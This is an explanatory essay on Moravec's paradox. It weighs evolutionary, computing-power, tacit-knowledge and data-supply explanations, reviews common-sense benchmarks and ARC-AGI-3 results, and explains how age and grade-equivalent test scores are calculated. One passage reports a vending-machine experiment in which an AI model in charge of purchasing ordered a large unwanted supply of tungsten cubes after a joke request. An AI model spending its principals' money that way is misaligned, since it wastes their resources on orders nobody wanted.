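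Narayanan's objection builds on Moravec's own claim that reasoning works only because much older, unconscious knowledge supports it. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may therefore not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire without that support. He points out that planning programs like Shakey's STRIPS worked only in closed domains, which are narrow settings, such as chess, whose rules can be stated completely. IBM's Watson likewise excelled in narrow demonstrations and failed in real-world use. Open domains, such as law or scientific research, require common sense, which Moravec had listed among the hard things. If Narayanan is right, reasoning in open domains should be about as hard to copy as the older skills it rests on. He offers this as speculation, and he distrusts AI researchers' theories about the brain in general.

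Language models can win medals in mathematics competitions while failing at mazes, so some reasoning does not depend on visual skill. But competition problems have fixed rules and definite answers, so they belong to a closed domain. In January 2026, Narayanan considered AI reasoning that could replace experts in open domains "still very much unsolved", though models have improved since.

Erdil's forecast that machines would take on abstract work before manual trades has held so far, since models have done better at mathematics than robots have at chores. But mathematics and software are also the fields with the most text to learn from, so this doesn't show that evolution explains the order.

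Walking and handling objects distinguish the two explanations better. Animals walked on land for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had hands like ours. If older skills are harder to copy, walking should be harder than handling objects, but robots learned to walk first. Walking on two legs is much more recent, which complicates the comparison, but the ages of the skills give no reason to expect robots to be so much better at walking than at handling objects.

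### Computing power

The computational explanation assumes that a machine needs about as much computation to match a skill as the brain uses for it. The brain uses a great deal of computation for seeing and moving and very little for arithmetic or checkers. Researchers had weak computers for decades, so they succeeded first at tasks that needed little computation.

Moravec estimated the brain's computation from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina reports on about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second, and each report signals an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work therefore comes to

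10<sup>6</sup> detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which makes 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

From 1960 to 1990, by Moravec's account, a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS, a thousandth of what it would take to match the retina alone. The same machine far outperformed people at arithmetic, because people are so bad at it. Someone doing a long sum on paper uses tens of billions of nerve cells to process about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform a 1-MIPS computer a millionfold. Chess falls between vision and arithmetic. The blog post *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* explains that chess involves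 strategic patterns that suit some human brains, but also rewards checking thousands of lines of play, which suits computers.

Robots improved quickly once they got faster computers in the 1990s. Moravec observed that 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) questioned this evidence because it came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these problems because they expected limited computing power to hold them back. Most worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Hanson argued that progress in the first group is weak evidence that faster computers would help with the second. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated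 knowledge", but he still thought computing power determined the rate of progress.

In the same exchange, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the brain. The retina is unusually regular, highly optimised and nearly flat, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network. Moravec admitted that the retina was untypical and that his figure could be too high or too low. His estimate had also grown over the years, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). Grace (2015) cites an even higher estimate by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

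| Method | Operations per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing switching in the brain and in circuits, 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | Moravec |
| Retina, scaled up by number of nerve cells, 1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | Moravec |
| Retina, scaled up by volume, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Moravec |
| Connections times firing rate, 2024 | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> | Erdil |
| Links between groups of cells in the cortex, 1998 | 10<sup>16</sup> | Sandberg |
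| Simulating every nerve cell's pulses, 2008 | 10<sup>18</sup> | Sandberg and Bostrom |

The last figure is for copying the brain's workings in detail, which should take more computation than matching what it does. The other estimates still differ by a factor of ten thousand.

Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue would take about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have looked just as plausible if his estimate had been ten times higher.

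Today's hardware has passed Moravec's estimate, since a single H100 chip falls within Erdil's range for a whole brain, yet robots still struggle with chores. This counts against Moravec's forecasts. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected a thousandfold increase in computer power to give robots the senses and movement of a reptile. By 2003 available power had grown about that much, and he compared the result to a guppy. He then predicted that, perhaps by 2020, robots with 10,000 MIPS could do almost any simple chore. Grace quotes him as saying that home computers already had that much power in 2009. In 2026 a robot with far more computing power still failed nearly half the time at three chores it had practised.

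Moravec's estimate, however, covers only the computing power needed to run an efficient program that already exists, not what it takes to find or train one. Computing power may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, which fits the rapid improvement in object recognition once decades-old methods ran on graphics processors. Speed also matters, and the language models that Anthropic tested were far too slow to balance a robot in real time.

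Moravec explained the order of skills by imagining a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he expected the peaks to be submerged within half a century. Machines acquired the lower skills in the order he described, but they have not acquired the peak skills together. They now converse fluently and many can walk, though their manual dexterity lags well behind. Although conversation is only part of social interaction, a single water level can't explain that gap.

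### Skills that people cannot describe

For decades, programmers had to write down a procedure before a computer could follow it. People can describe how they do long division, but not how they recognise a friend or keep their balance. The skills that people can describe should therefore be the first that machines learn. Minsky's remark that people are least aware of what their minds do best is consistent with this explanation. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the general point in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." In 2014 the economist David Autor named this *Polanyi's paradox* and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over.

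Polanyi's paradox separates the tasks that are easy for machines from the hard ones differently than Moravec's does. Autor found that computers had replaced routine work such as bookkeeping, which people can reduce to explicit steps. Cooking, cleaning, persuading people and solving new problems were all harder to automate, because nobody can write down rules for them. A skilled lawyer's judgement is as hard to put into rules as a waiter's balance, so both should be hard for a programmed machine.

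Moravec also thought that early AI had relied too much on what people can report. In his exchange with Hanson he called it "a giant mistake" to seek full intelligence by skimming the conscious surface of human thought. But introspection doesn't fully explain the early successes. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) points out that the program Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1956 found its proofs by massive searches, and that a later geometry program also relied on large searches. Deep Blue's team did not design it to think like a human player, and it beat Kasparov without copying his sense of a good position, which he could hardly have written down.

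A reader of Narayanan's essay suggests a simpler reason why formal tasks came first. People invented formal systems by leaving out the noise of the real world, then built computers on those systems. A chess position is already in the form a computer needs, whether or not anyone can explain how to play well.

Learning from examples should have removed the obstacle, because a program can work out a skill from recordings without anyone having to describe it. Moravec (1998) recalls that programs for reading printed text used hand-written detectors for the parts of letters in the late 1980s, and that within a decade the best ones learned everything from examples. In 1992 the speech recogniser Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. Programs later learned to recognise faces and objects, and language models now write persuasive paragraphs, a task once given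 as an example of a skill without rules.

If people's inability to describe their skills were still the main cause, the inversion should have faded once machines could learn from examples. It has faded for speech and object recognition, and in 2025 and 2026 robots improved at chores by copying people who could demonstrate skills they couldn't describe. But robots still have trouble with touch, and the difficulty of describing skills doesn't explain why learning from examples works so much better for speech than for gripping objects.

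The obstacle may remain in another form for a system that learns mostly from text, since text contains only what people have put into words. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, 2026) argues that a digital system need not depend on text, because pictures and sound can carry much of what words leave out. A theorem of signal processing guarantees that a program can rebuild a continuous signal exactly from samples taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. The paper concludes that a machine could in principle learn how objects behave without a body, but concedes that this would be "extremely inefficient" and that a body might be the only practical way.

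### Data and feedback

One explanation is that the order in which machines acquire skills depends on the supply of examples to learn from and attempts that can be scored, not on how old a skill is or how much computation it takes. People have written an enormous amount of text, and computers can immediately check many answers in mathematics and programming. There is no comparable record of what hands feel, and robots that practise on real objects are slow and break things.

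Narayanan suggests that a lack of *verifiers*, meaning reliable ways to check an answer, may limit AI in law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out as quickly which are good. In medicine, the limit may be how much anyone knows. He notes that both limits would apply to human reasoning too, and that neither has anything to do with biology. This offers a mechanism for his distinction between closed and open domains, since the rules that define a closed domain usually also make it possible to score an attempt.

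The table applies the two conditions to a few skills.

| Skill | Examples to learn from | Can a program score an attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Unlimited, from games against itself | Yes, the rules decide who won |
| Programming | Large public collections of code | Often, by running the code |
| Legal argument | Plenty of text | Not reliably |
| Walking | Unlimited, in simulation | Yes, a fall is easy to detect |
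| Folding laundry | Only what people demonstrate or film | With difficulty |

This explanation predicts, roughly correctly, that machines would learn chess, programming and walking before law and laundry, although walking is physical and law is not. Unlike the accounts based on evolution and computing power, it explains why robots' legs have advanced faster than their hands. It also fits Erdil's list of the skills that would come next. He chose software partly because its training data is abundant, and he expected a shortage of data to slow the automation of management.

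Figure's household trials come closest to a direct test of the effect of data. The robot trained on videos of people did much better than the version trained without them, though the evidence comes from the company itself. Videos don't record touch, so it's unclear how much a robot can learn from them.

Other results fit the data-supply explanation less well. A programmer could generate any number of grids and mazes with exact answers, yet models have done badly at counting zeros in a grid and following lines through a maze. Extra training on picture puzzles did not improve the tracking score of Chen and colleagues' small model. Developers may not have trained models much on such tasks, since few customers need them. But some image encoders discard fine detail before the language model receives it, and training on more mazes won't help if the lines are lost this way. Data supply can also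 be an after-the-fact explanation, if people notice that a skill had plenty of data only once a machine has learned it.

Scarce data explains why robots are slow to learn to handle cups, but not why children learn quickly without hundreds of recorded demonstrations for each new task. Erdil's version of the evolutionary account explains this by proposing that people inherit an efficient way of learning such skills. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different forecasts. An advantage that took evolution hundreds of millions of years may last a long time, whereas a shortage of data can end as soon as someone finds an easier way to record or score a skill. Narayanan warns against relying on either forecast. People once cited computer vision as a hard problem that proved the paradox, but they stopped after 2012. He thinks a sudden breakthrough in robotics is just as possible.

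## Whether language models have weakened the paradox

Telling a cup from a chair was once a standard example of a task that a child could do easily and a computer could not do. In 2012 a neural network running on graphics processors entered the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The network missed the right answer for 15.3% of the photographs, while the next-best entry missed 26.2%. By 2015 the best network missed only 3.6%, while a volunteer who had practised for the task missed 5.1%. The human figure is one person's score, and the categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart. Still, object recognition had stopped being an example of the paradox within about three years.

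Other visual skills remained hard for machines. In January 2026 the best vision-language models still lost track of lines that an adult can follow with a finger. This precedent suggests that language models can very quickly acquire a skill that is easy for people but has been hard for machines, while related skills may remain hard.

### Common sense in words

Pinker and Minsky both considered everyday conversation easy for people and hard for machines. For decades, the obvious way to give a computer the common sense it needed was to enter it by hand. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to do this, and his staff entered millions of everyday facts and rules. Language models instead learned to predict text, and their grasp of everyday matters improved as developers trained larger models on more of it.

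Language models can now hold a conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. Ma and Narayanan cite this experiment as proof that the statistics of a huge amount of text are enough to imitate human conversation, without any link between the words and the things they stand for. But a five-minute chat tests how well a program passes for a person, not whether it has common sense.

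Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a more direct test in 2012, the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972. In one schema, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar does not determine the answer, so the reader has to know how containers work. Random guessing gives an average score of 50%.

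| Date of score | Test | Best model or the model named | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Pronoun problems in the first Winograd contest | 58% | About 92% on the original schemas |
| 2019 | WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems | 79.1% | 94% |
| 2019 | HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending for an everyday scene | 47.3% | 95.6% |
| March 2023 | WinoGrande | 87.5% (GPT-4) | 94% |
| March 2023 | HellaSwag | 95.3% (GPT-4) | 95.6% |
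| October 2024 | SimpleBench, trick questions about everyday situations | 41.7% (o1-preview) | 83.7% |
| November 2025 | SimpleBench | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 83.7% |

By 2019 models had passed 90% on the original schemas, and Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote a paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Some of that success came from shortcuts. The schemas were on the internet, so models could learn them in training, and in some schemas one answer was more closely associated with the surrounding words. WinoGrande used a program to filter out problems with such associations, but models caught up a few years later.

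SimpleBench uses questions meant to be harder for models but not for people. In one, someone adds ice cubes to a frying pan minute by minute while an egg fries in it, and the solver must say how many whole cubes are left. The question includes numbers that suggest a calculation, but the ice has melted. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, but that is a small sample for a baseline. Because the questions were chosen to mislead models, a low score shows a weakness but is little evidence of how common that weakness is. Models still gained almost 35 points in 13 months. Gemini 3 Pro is ten months older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so the last gap in the table is not necessarily the current one.

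These scores are good evidence that language models have weakened the paradox. Moravec listed common sense, along with perception and movement, among the things computers were worst at. That is no longer true of common sense, at least in words, and researchers did not have to solve robotics first to change it.

### Talking about the world and acting in it

The mathematician David Mumford, who also worked on computer vision, doubts that language models have weakened the paradox. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, Mumford (2026) argues that they do not understand even the phrase "real world", because they have no senses and have learned from writings that describe a vast number of different worlds. A model can answer a question about ice in a pan using only sentences about ice and pans. But Mumford says it remains extremely difficult for robots to cross a crowded room and handle everything within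 reach, as a toddler does.

Some of this was already out of date. Many current models take pictures as input, so "no senses" is too strong. Mumford also lists folding clothes among the things robots had not achieved, but they had done it by May 2026. Still, the difference between describing a task and doing it is real. The language models that Anthropic tested on robots can explain how to put a plate on a stove, but even the best rarely managed such jobs when it had to choose each movement itself.

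Mumford's worry extends beyond bodies. He thinks that models also lack agency, the power to act in the world and plan with other people, and he compares a good employee's work with the cooperative play of small children. One of his examples is an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. An employee asked for a cube of tungsten as a joke, and the model ordered a whole supply that nobody wanted. If asked, it could presumably have explained that few people buy tungsten cubes at work. Mumford notes that planning develops over some twenty years in people, with a spurt in adolescence. If he is right, models lack a late skill as well as the early ones, which does not fit a simple story in which they acquire adult skills first and childhood skills later.

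Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (not Arvind Narayanan) agree that predicting text does not teach a system what causes what, and that a system must act and observe the results to learn this. But they argue that it does not need a body, because a digital environment with consistent rules is enough. Their example is a program that must earn money online within a set time, by selling code or data processing, and learns which methods pay. In spring 2026, a set of small video games began to provide evidence on whether models could learn this way.

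### ARC-AGI-3

The games come from ARC Prize, a foundation built around AI researcher François Chollet's work that makes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Its earlier sets showed a few examples of a pattern on a coloured grid and asked for the next one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in a public contest reached 24% on the second set, ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5, a commercial model running on far more computing power, had reached 90.4% by July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

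ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games with several levels. Players don't know the rules or the goal at the start, so they have to try things out, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan. According to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, the games draw only on core knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist, and contain no language or trivia.

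Success alone does not earn full marks. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If that baseline is h actions and the model needs a actions, the model's score for the level is

s = (h / a)²

up to a cap, and an unfinished level scores nothing. With a baseline of 20 actions, a model that needs 40 gets 25%, and one that needs 200 gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that a model failed, or that it succeeded after a great deal of fumbling.

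ARC Prize (2026) announced the games with the figures "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." A later revision put the best model of that spring, Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. The human figure reflects how ARC Prize chose the games. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it. People can therefore finish every game, but most of those who tried may have failed at some of them. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

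Scores then rose within months, partly because of the *harness*, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Best at launch | Unpublished | Standard | 0.26% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Unpublished | Standard | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
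| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference. The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old material, and it almost tripled the score with a sixth of the output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a fair comparison between companies requires one harness without any company's special settings.

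Both sides have a point because they are measuring different things. A person playing a game remembers the last ten minutes without trying. The standard harness requires a model to maintain that memory itself by choosing which notes to keep, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should be able to do this. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than extra reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which works like OpenAI's version. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning set to "none" beat the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. Many press reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared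 Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On the standard harness alone, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still large.

### What the games say about order

In the same month, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Almost nobody in ARC Prize's sample of the public could have solved any of these problems, so the games are clearly much easier for people.

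For the machine, the order depends on the harness. On the standard harness, Astra did worse on the games than on the mathematics, which is an inversion. With the adapter, it scored close to 100% on both, so the two cannot be ranked. Even the inversion on the standard harness is somewhat uncertain, because one percentage measures efficiency and the other measures the share of problems solved. The clearest inversion is between the games and olympiad mathematics. Models had reached gold-medal level in olympiad mathematics in 2025, when nothing came near solving the games that ARC Prize released the following spring.

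ARC Prize builds its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for current models, so every new set will start with a gap between the two. The initial gap is not evidence that tasks easy for people are generally hard for machines. How long the gap lasts is more informative, because the designers do not control it. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. Instead, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By September, the gap that opened in March had closed on one of the two harnesses.

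Astra turned an unfamiliar game into a formal problem, the kind computers have always been good at. A person sees the game as a picture, whereas the model receives the grid as text. It kept compact notes in a sort of algebra, recording each object's position, the rules it had inferred and its next few moves in order. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and do not represent the real world's open-endedness. Astra's results support Ma and Narayanan's claim that a program can learn causes and effects by acting in a digital environment, but they are not evidence about whether a machine can handle a cup.

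Later claims suggest that models already had the ability before September. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, whose verified score is 30.2%, completed every level when it ran on the company's own harness. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* lists runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score on the public games, and one, labelled "cold", in which it finished 180 of the 183 levels. Both companies offer harnesses to developers, and anyone could study the public games for months, so these claims still need checking. If they hold up, much of the apparent lack of ability in July came from models having nowhere to keep notes.

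When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on the release as roughly when artificial general intelligence arrived. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes independent sources who question how much the scores depended on the setup.

### Three positions

People now draw three different conclusions about the paradox, and they are partly talking about different claims.

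The first position is that the paradox survives. Mumford does not use the name, but he argues that machines that write essays still cannot do what a toddler does. His claim is about how well today's systems perform, and the robots' results support it for handling objects. Erdil takes the same position in predicting that machines will take over abstract work before manual work.

On the second view, the paradox now covers only bodily skill. Ma and Narayanan come close to this view when they concede that physical intuition may require a body, though they add that intelligence does not require physical intuition. This view also describes current scores, and it fits them better than the original sentence does, since machines no longer do badly at conversation and verbal common sense. But the line between bodily and other skills is not quite the right one. Robots walk well but handle objects badly,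 though both are bodily skills. Following a line through a tangle needs no body, yet vision-language models have done it badly. Driving takes perception and movement, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* calls self-driving cars "already much safer than human drivers". The skills that remain hard are closer to handling unfamiliar objects, plus some kinds of careful looking.

Arvind Narayanan holds the third position, that Moravec's paradox was never a law. He objects to the general rule, and above all to its use as a forecast. He thinks it has misled people into alarm about machines that will soon out-reason everyone and into false comfort about robots. He also distinguishes a breakthrough from its effects, which can come much later. Factories took some forty years to replace steam with electric power, and Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago. So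 even if the rule correctly predicted the order in which machines gain skills, it would be a poor guide to which jobs change first.

Language models weaken some of the remaining claims but not others. The historical order still holds, since programs proved theorems in 1956 and held a decent conversation more than sixty years later. Conversation also arrived only with models that use enormous amounts of computation, roughly as Moravec would have expected. On engineering effort, language models are evidence against him, at least for common sense. One general method of learning from text achieved more than decades of typing in facts, and the people who built the models did not have to understand common sense to get it.

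## How age and grade scores are made

People who describe a machine as "at the level of a six-year-old" are using a unit from the testing of schoolchildren. In the early 1900s, French psychologists began to express a child's level as an age, and test publishers still report scores in years and school grades. The calculation is short, and it determines which conclusions such a score can support.

### Mental age

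In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test to identify children who needed special help at school, without relying on a teacher's opinion. They revised it in 1908 and 1911. Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter of a handbook on educational testing, that children aged 3 to 13 worked through short tasks that Binet and Simon had assigned to particular ages. The tasks a child could complete determined the child's intellectual level, later called *mental age*.

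Suppose a test of this kind has five tasks for each age and counts each task as a fifth of a year. A child who passes everything up to age seven, three of the tasks for age eight and one for age nine has a mental age of 7 + 3/5 + 1/5, or 7.8 years. This child has passed a task meant for nine-year-olds and failed two meant for eight-year-olds, so even in this example the mental age only roughly describes what the child can do.

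Binet and Simon called their scale "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" and knew that it did not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length. They considered it good enough for practical purposes. In 1925 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone placed all their tasks on one continuous scale of difficulty and found them crowded in some ranges and sparse in others. A year of mental age could therefore represent a small or large increase in difficulty.

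Testers at first compared a child's mental age with the child's actual age by subtracting one from the other. But a child of four who is two years behind differs far more from other children than a twelve-year-old who is two years behind. The German psychologist William Stern therefore divided mental age by actual age, which gives 0.5 for the four-year-old and 0.83 for the twelve-year-old. In *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, Stern explains that he wanted a number that would stay the same as a child grew up, and that would equal 1 for a normal child of any age. Lewis Terman later multiplied the quotient by 100 in his Stanford-Binet test of 1916, without mentioning Stern, according to *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts*. This gave the intelligence quotient its familiar form:

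IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

A six-year-old with a mental age of 7.8 has an IQ of 130 by this formula.

### From a raw score to an age

Publishers now usually calculate age scores from total scores. They first give the test to a *norm sample*, a group of people chosen to represent those the test is for. The publisher HMH defines the *age equivalent* of a score as the age at which that score is the median, so that half of the children of that age score higher and half lower. An age equivalent of 7-5 means seven years and five months.

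The table gives invented norms for a vocabulary test of 60 words.

| Age | Median number of words correct | What one more correct word adds to the age equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 1.5 months |
| 7 | 24 | 2 months |
| 8 | 30 | 2 months |
| 9 | 36 | 3 months |
| 10 | 40 | 4 months |
| 11 | 43 | 6 months |
| 12 | 45 | 1 year |
| 13 | 46 | 1 year |
| 14 and 15 | 47 | 2 years |
| 16 | 48 | |

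Suppose that a child gets 33 words right. No age in the table has a median of 33, so the publisher interpolates, which means assuming that the median rises steadily from 30 at age eight to 36 at age nine:

8 + (33 − 30)/(36 − 30) = 8.5 years, or 8-6

Around this age, the median rises by six words in twelve months, so each extra word adds two months. Between 12 and 13 it rises by only one word, so that word adds a whole year. The step from 47 to 48 words adds two years if 47 is counted as the score of the younger age. A pupil who knows 45 words one day and makes three lucky guesses the next would move from 12-0 to 16-0.

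Ordinary differences between children also look alarming in the flat part of the table. Suppose a quarter of twelve-year-olds score below 41, and a score of 41 has an age equivalent of 10-4. A twelve-year-old who scores 41 then seems almost two years behind, although a quarter of the age group did worse.

Scores on real tests flatten out similarly. In *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions*, Bloom, Hill and colleagues (2008) found large yearly gains in the first school grades on seven national achievement tests, and gradually smaller ones later. *Benchmarks for Expected Annual Academic Growth for Students in the Bottom Quartile* found a similar decline among weaker pupils. Although Pearson publishes tests, its *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* advises against using age and grade equivalents to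 diagnose children or decide on their placement.

### Thurstone's objections

In 1926 Thurstone, in *The Mental Age Concept*, declared mental age a failure, partly because average scores stop rising sometime in the teens. If people of 16 and of 40 have the same average score, that score corresponds to a mental age of 16, 40 and every age in between. Testers avoided this problem by arbitrarily calling the average performance of 16- or 18-year-olds the adult level. But then Stern's quotient gives an average 40-year-old with a mental age of 16 an IQ of 100 × 16/40, or 40, instead of 100.

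Some people concluded from the US Army's intelligence tests that the average adult had a mental age of 12 or 13. Thurstone recounts that the journalist Walter Lippmann mocked this conclusion, because the average adult cannot score below the adult average, and the Army's results were at least as good a standard for adults as a few hundred tests of schoolchildren.

Thurstone also noticed that testers used two definitions of mental age. Under the usual one, which corresponds to today's age equivalent, a child's mental age is the age at which the child's score is average. Under the other, it is the average age of everyone who gets that score. The two would agree only if scores depended on age alone. Suppose that average scores rise in a straight line with age, and average age rises in a straight line with scores. Let M be the average age in the sample, r the correlation between age and score,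 and x the mental age under the usual definition. The mental age under the other definition is then

x′ = M + r²(x − M)

With M = 11 and r = 0.8, a mental age of 8 becomes 11 − 0.64 × 3, or about 9.1. The same child's mental age is about a year higher under one definition than under the other, because in this sample the children who score like an average eight-year-old include more weak ten-year-olds than strong six-year-olds. The result would also change if the testers recruited children of other ages.

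Thurstone proposed replacing mental age with a percentile, the percentage of people of the same age who score lower. A percentile works for adults as well as children. It also lets us compare a child with other age groups, as mental age was meant to do. For example, an eight-year-old at the 70th percentile for eight-year-olds might be at the 50th percentile for ten-year-olds.

### The fifth-grader with a score of grade 8

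A *grade equivalent* uses school grades and months instead of ages. Betebenner and DePascale (2024), in *The Time Trap*, define it as the median score of pupils in a given grade at a given time in the school year. On a sixth-grade reading test, 6.0 is the median score of pupils at the start of sixth grade, and 6.9 is the median at the end. The dot separates the grade from the month and is not a decimal point.

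If a fifth-grader gets a grade equivalent of 8.0 on a fifth-grade mathematics test, the child scored as well as a typical pupil starting eighth grade would be expected to score on the same test. Both get most of the questions right because the questions cover fifth-grade work. Under the Common Core standards, pupils learn to solve linear equations in eighth grade, and a fifth-grade test would not normally include any. The score is therefore not evidence that the child has mastered eighth-grade mathematics.

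An eighth-grade score may come from a test that no eighth-grader took. Betebenner and DePascale explain that publishers usually estimate such scores rather than observe them. A publisher can put some of the same questions in the tests for neighbouring grades, use them to place all the tests on one *vertical scale*, and then estimate how pupils in other grades would have scored. Equally reasonable ways of building this scale give different results.

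Low scores are even harder to interpret. A grade equivalent of 4.9 on a sixth-grade test could describe how a typical pupil at the end of fourth grade would do on that test, or how this sixth-grader would do on the fourth-grade test. The guides for parents rarely explain which. A pupil below grade level doesn't necessarily have a problem, because by definition half of the norm sample at the start of sixth grade scores below 6.0. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How we should better comprehend grade level reading* (2026) complains that people still treat reading levels as if they were as precise as laboratory measurements.

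By the 1980s, many specialists no longer favoured grade equivalents. In 1981 the International Reading Association urged testers to abandon them, a call quoted by MetaMetrics, which sells a competing scale. After the pandemic, the same idea returned as "months of learning" that pupils had lost. Betebenner and DePascale found that in one state's data the average mathematics score rose by 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how far scores spread around the average) between third and fourth grade. At that rate, a pupil one standard deviation above the average is about 2.4 years ahead (1/0.41), so ordinary differences within one classroom amount to years.

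Betebenner and DePascale then tested whether a "year of learning" makes sense for individual pupils by checking how many made two years' progress in one year. In a state with about 65,000 pupils in each grade, roughly a third of third-graders did. About a quarter of the highest-scoring fifth of third-graders made no progress or went backwards. Three other states gave similar results. They do not believe that so many children learn twice as fast as normal or learn nothing, and conclude that vertical scales do not support converting score gains into time.

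They do accept a coarser statement, that a pupil made more or less than a typical year's progress. The testing expert Andrew Ho, who has criticised the conversion into months, has also come to tolerate some simplification in public because he doesn't want people to stop listening. This is a reasonable defence of a rough figure for a whole country, but it doesn't help a parent who wants to know what one child can do.

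### What people take the label to mean

When people say that someone is at the level of a six-year-old, they may mean any of three things:

- The person's score equals the typical score of a six-year-old on this test.
- The person can do what a six-year-old can do in the area that the test covers.
- The person will perform like a six-year-old on other tasks as well.

An adult who has studied Spanish for a year might take a Spanish version of the 60-word test, with norms from Spanish-speaking children. If the same table applies and she gets 16 words right, her score equals the median for six-year-olds, as long as she took the test under the same conditions as the norm sample. But a Spanish six-year-old can follow two relatives arguing at dinner, which she can't do, and she can drive a car and fill in a tax return, which the child can't do.

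A total score doesn't show which questions a person answered correctly. Two children who each know 33 of the 60 words may have only six in common. Binet and Simon's mental age depended on passing particular tasks that they had assigned to particular ages, but a modern age equivalent depends only on the number of correct answers.

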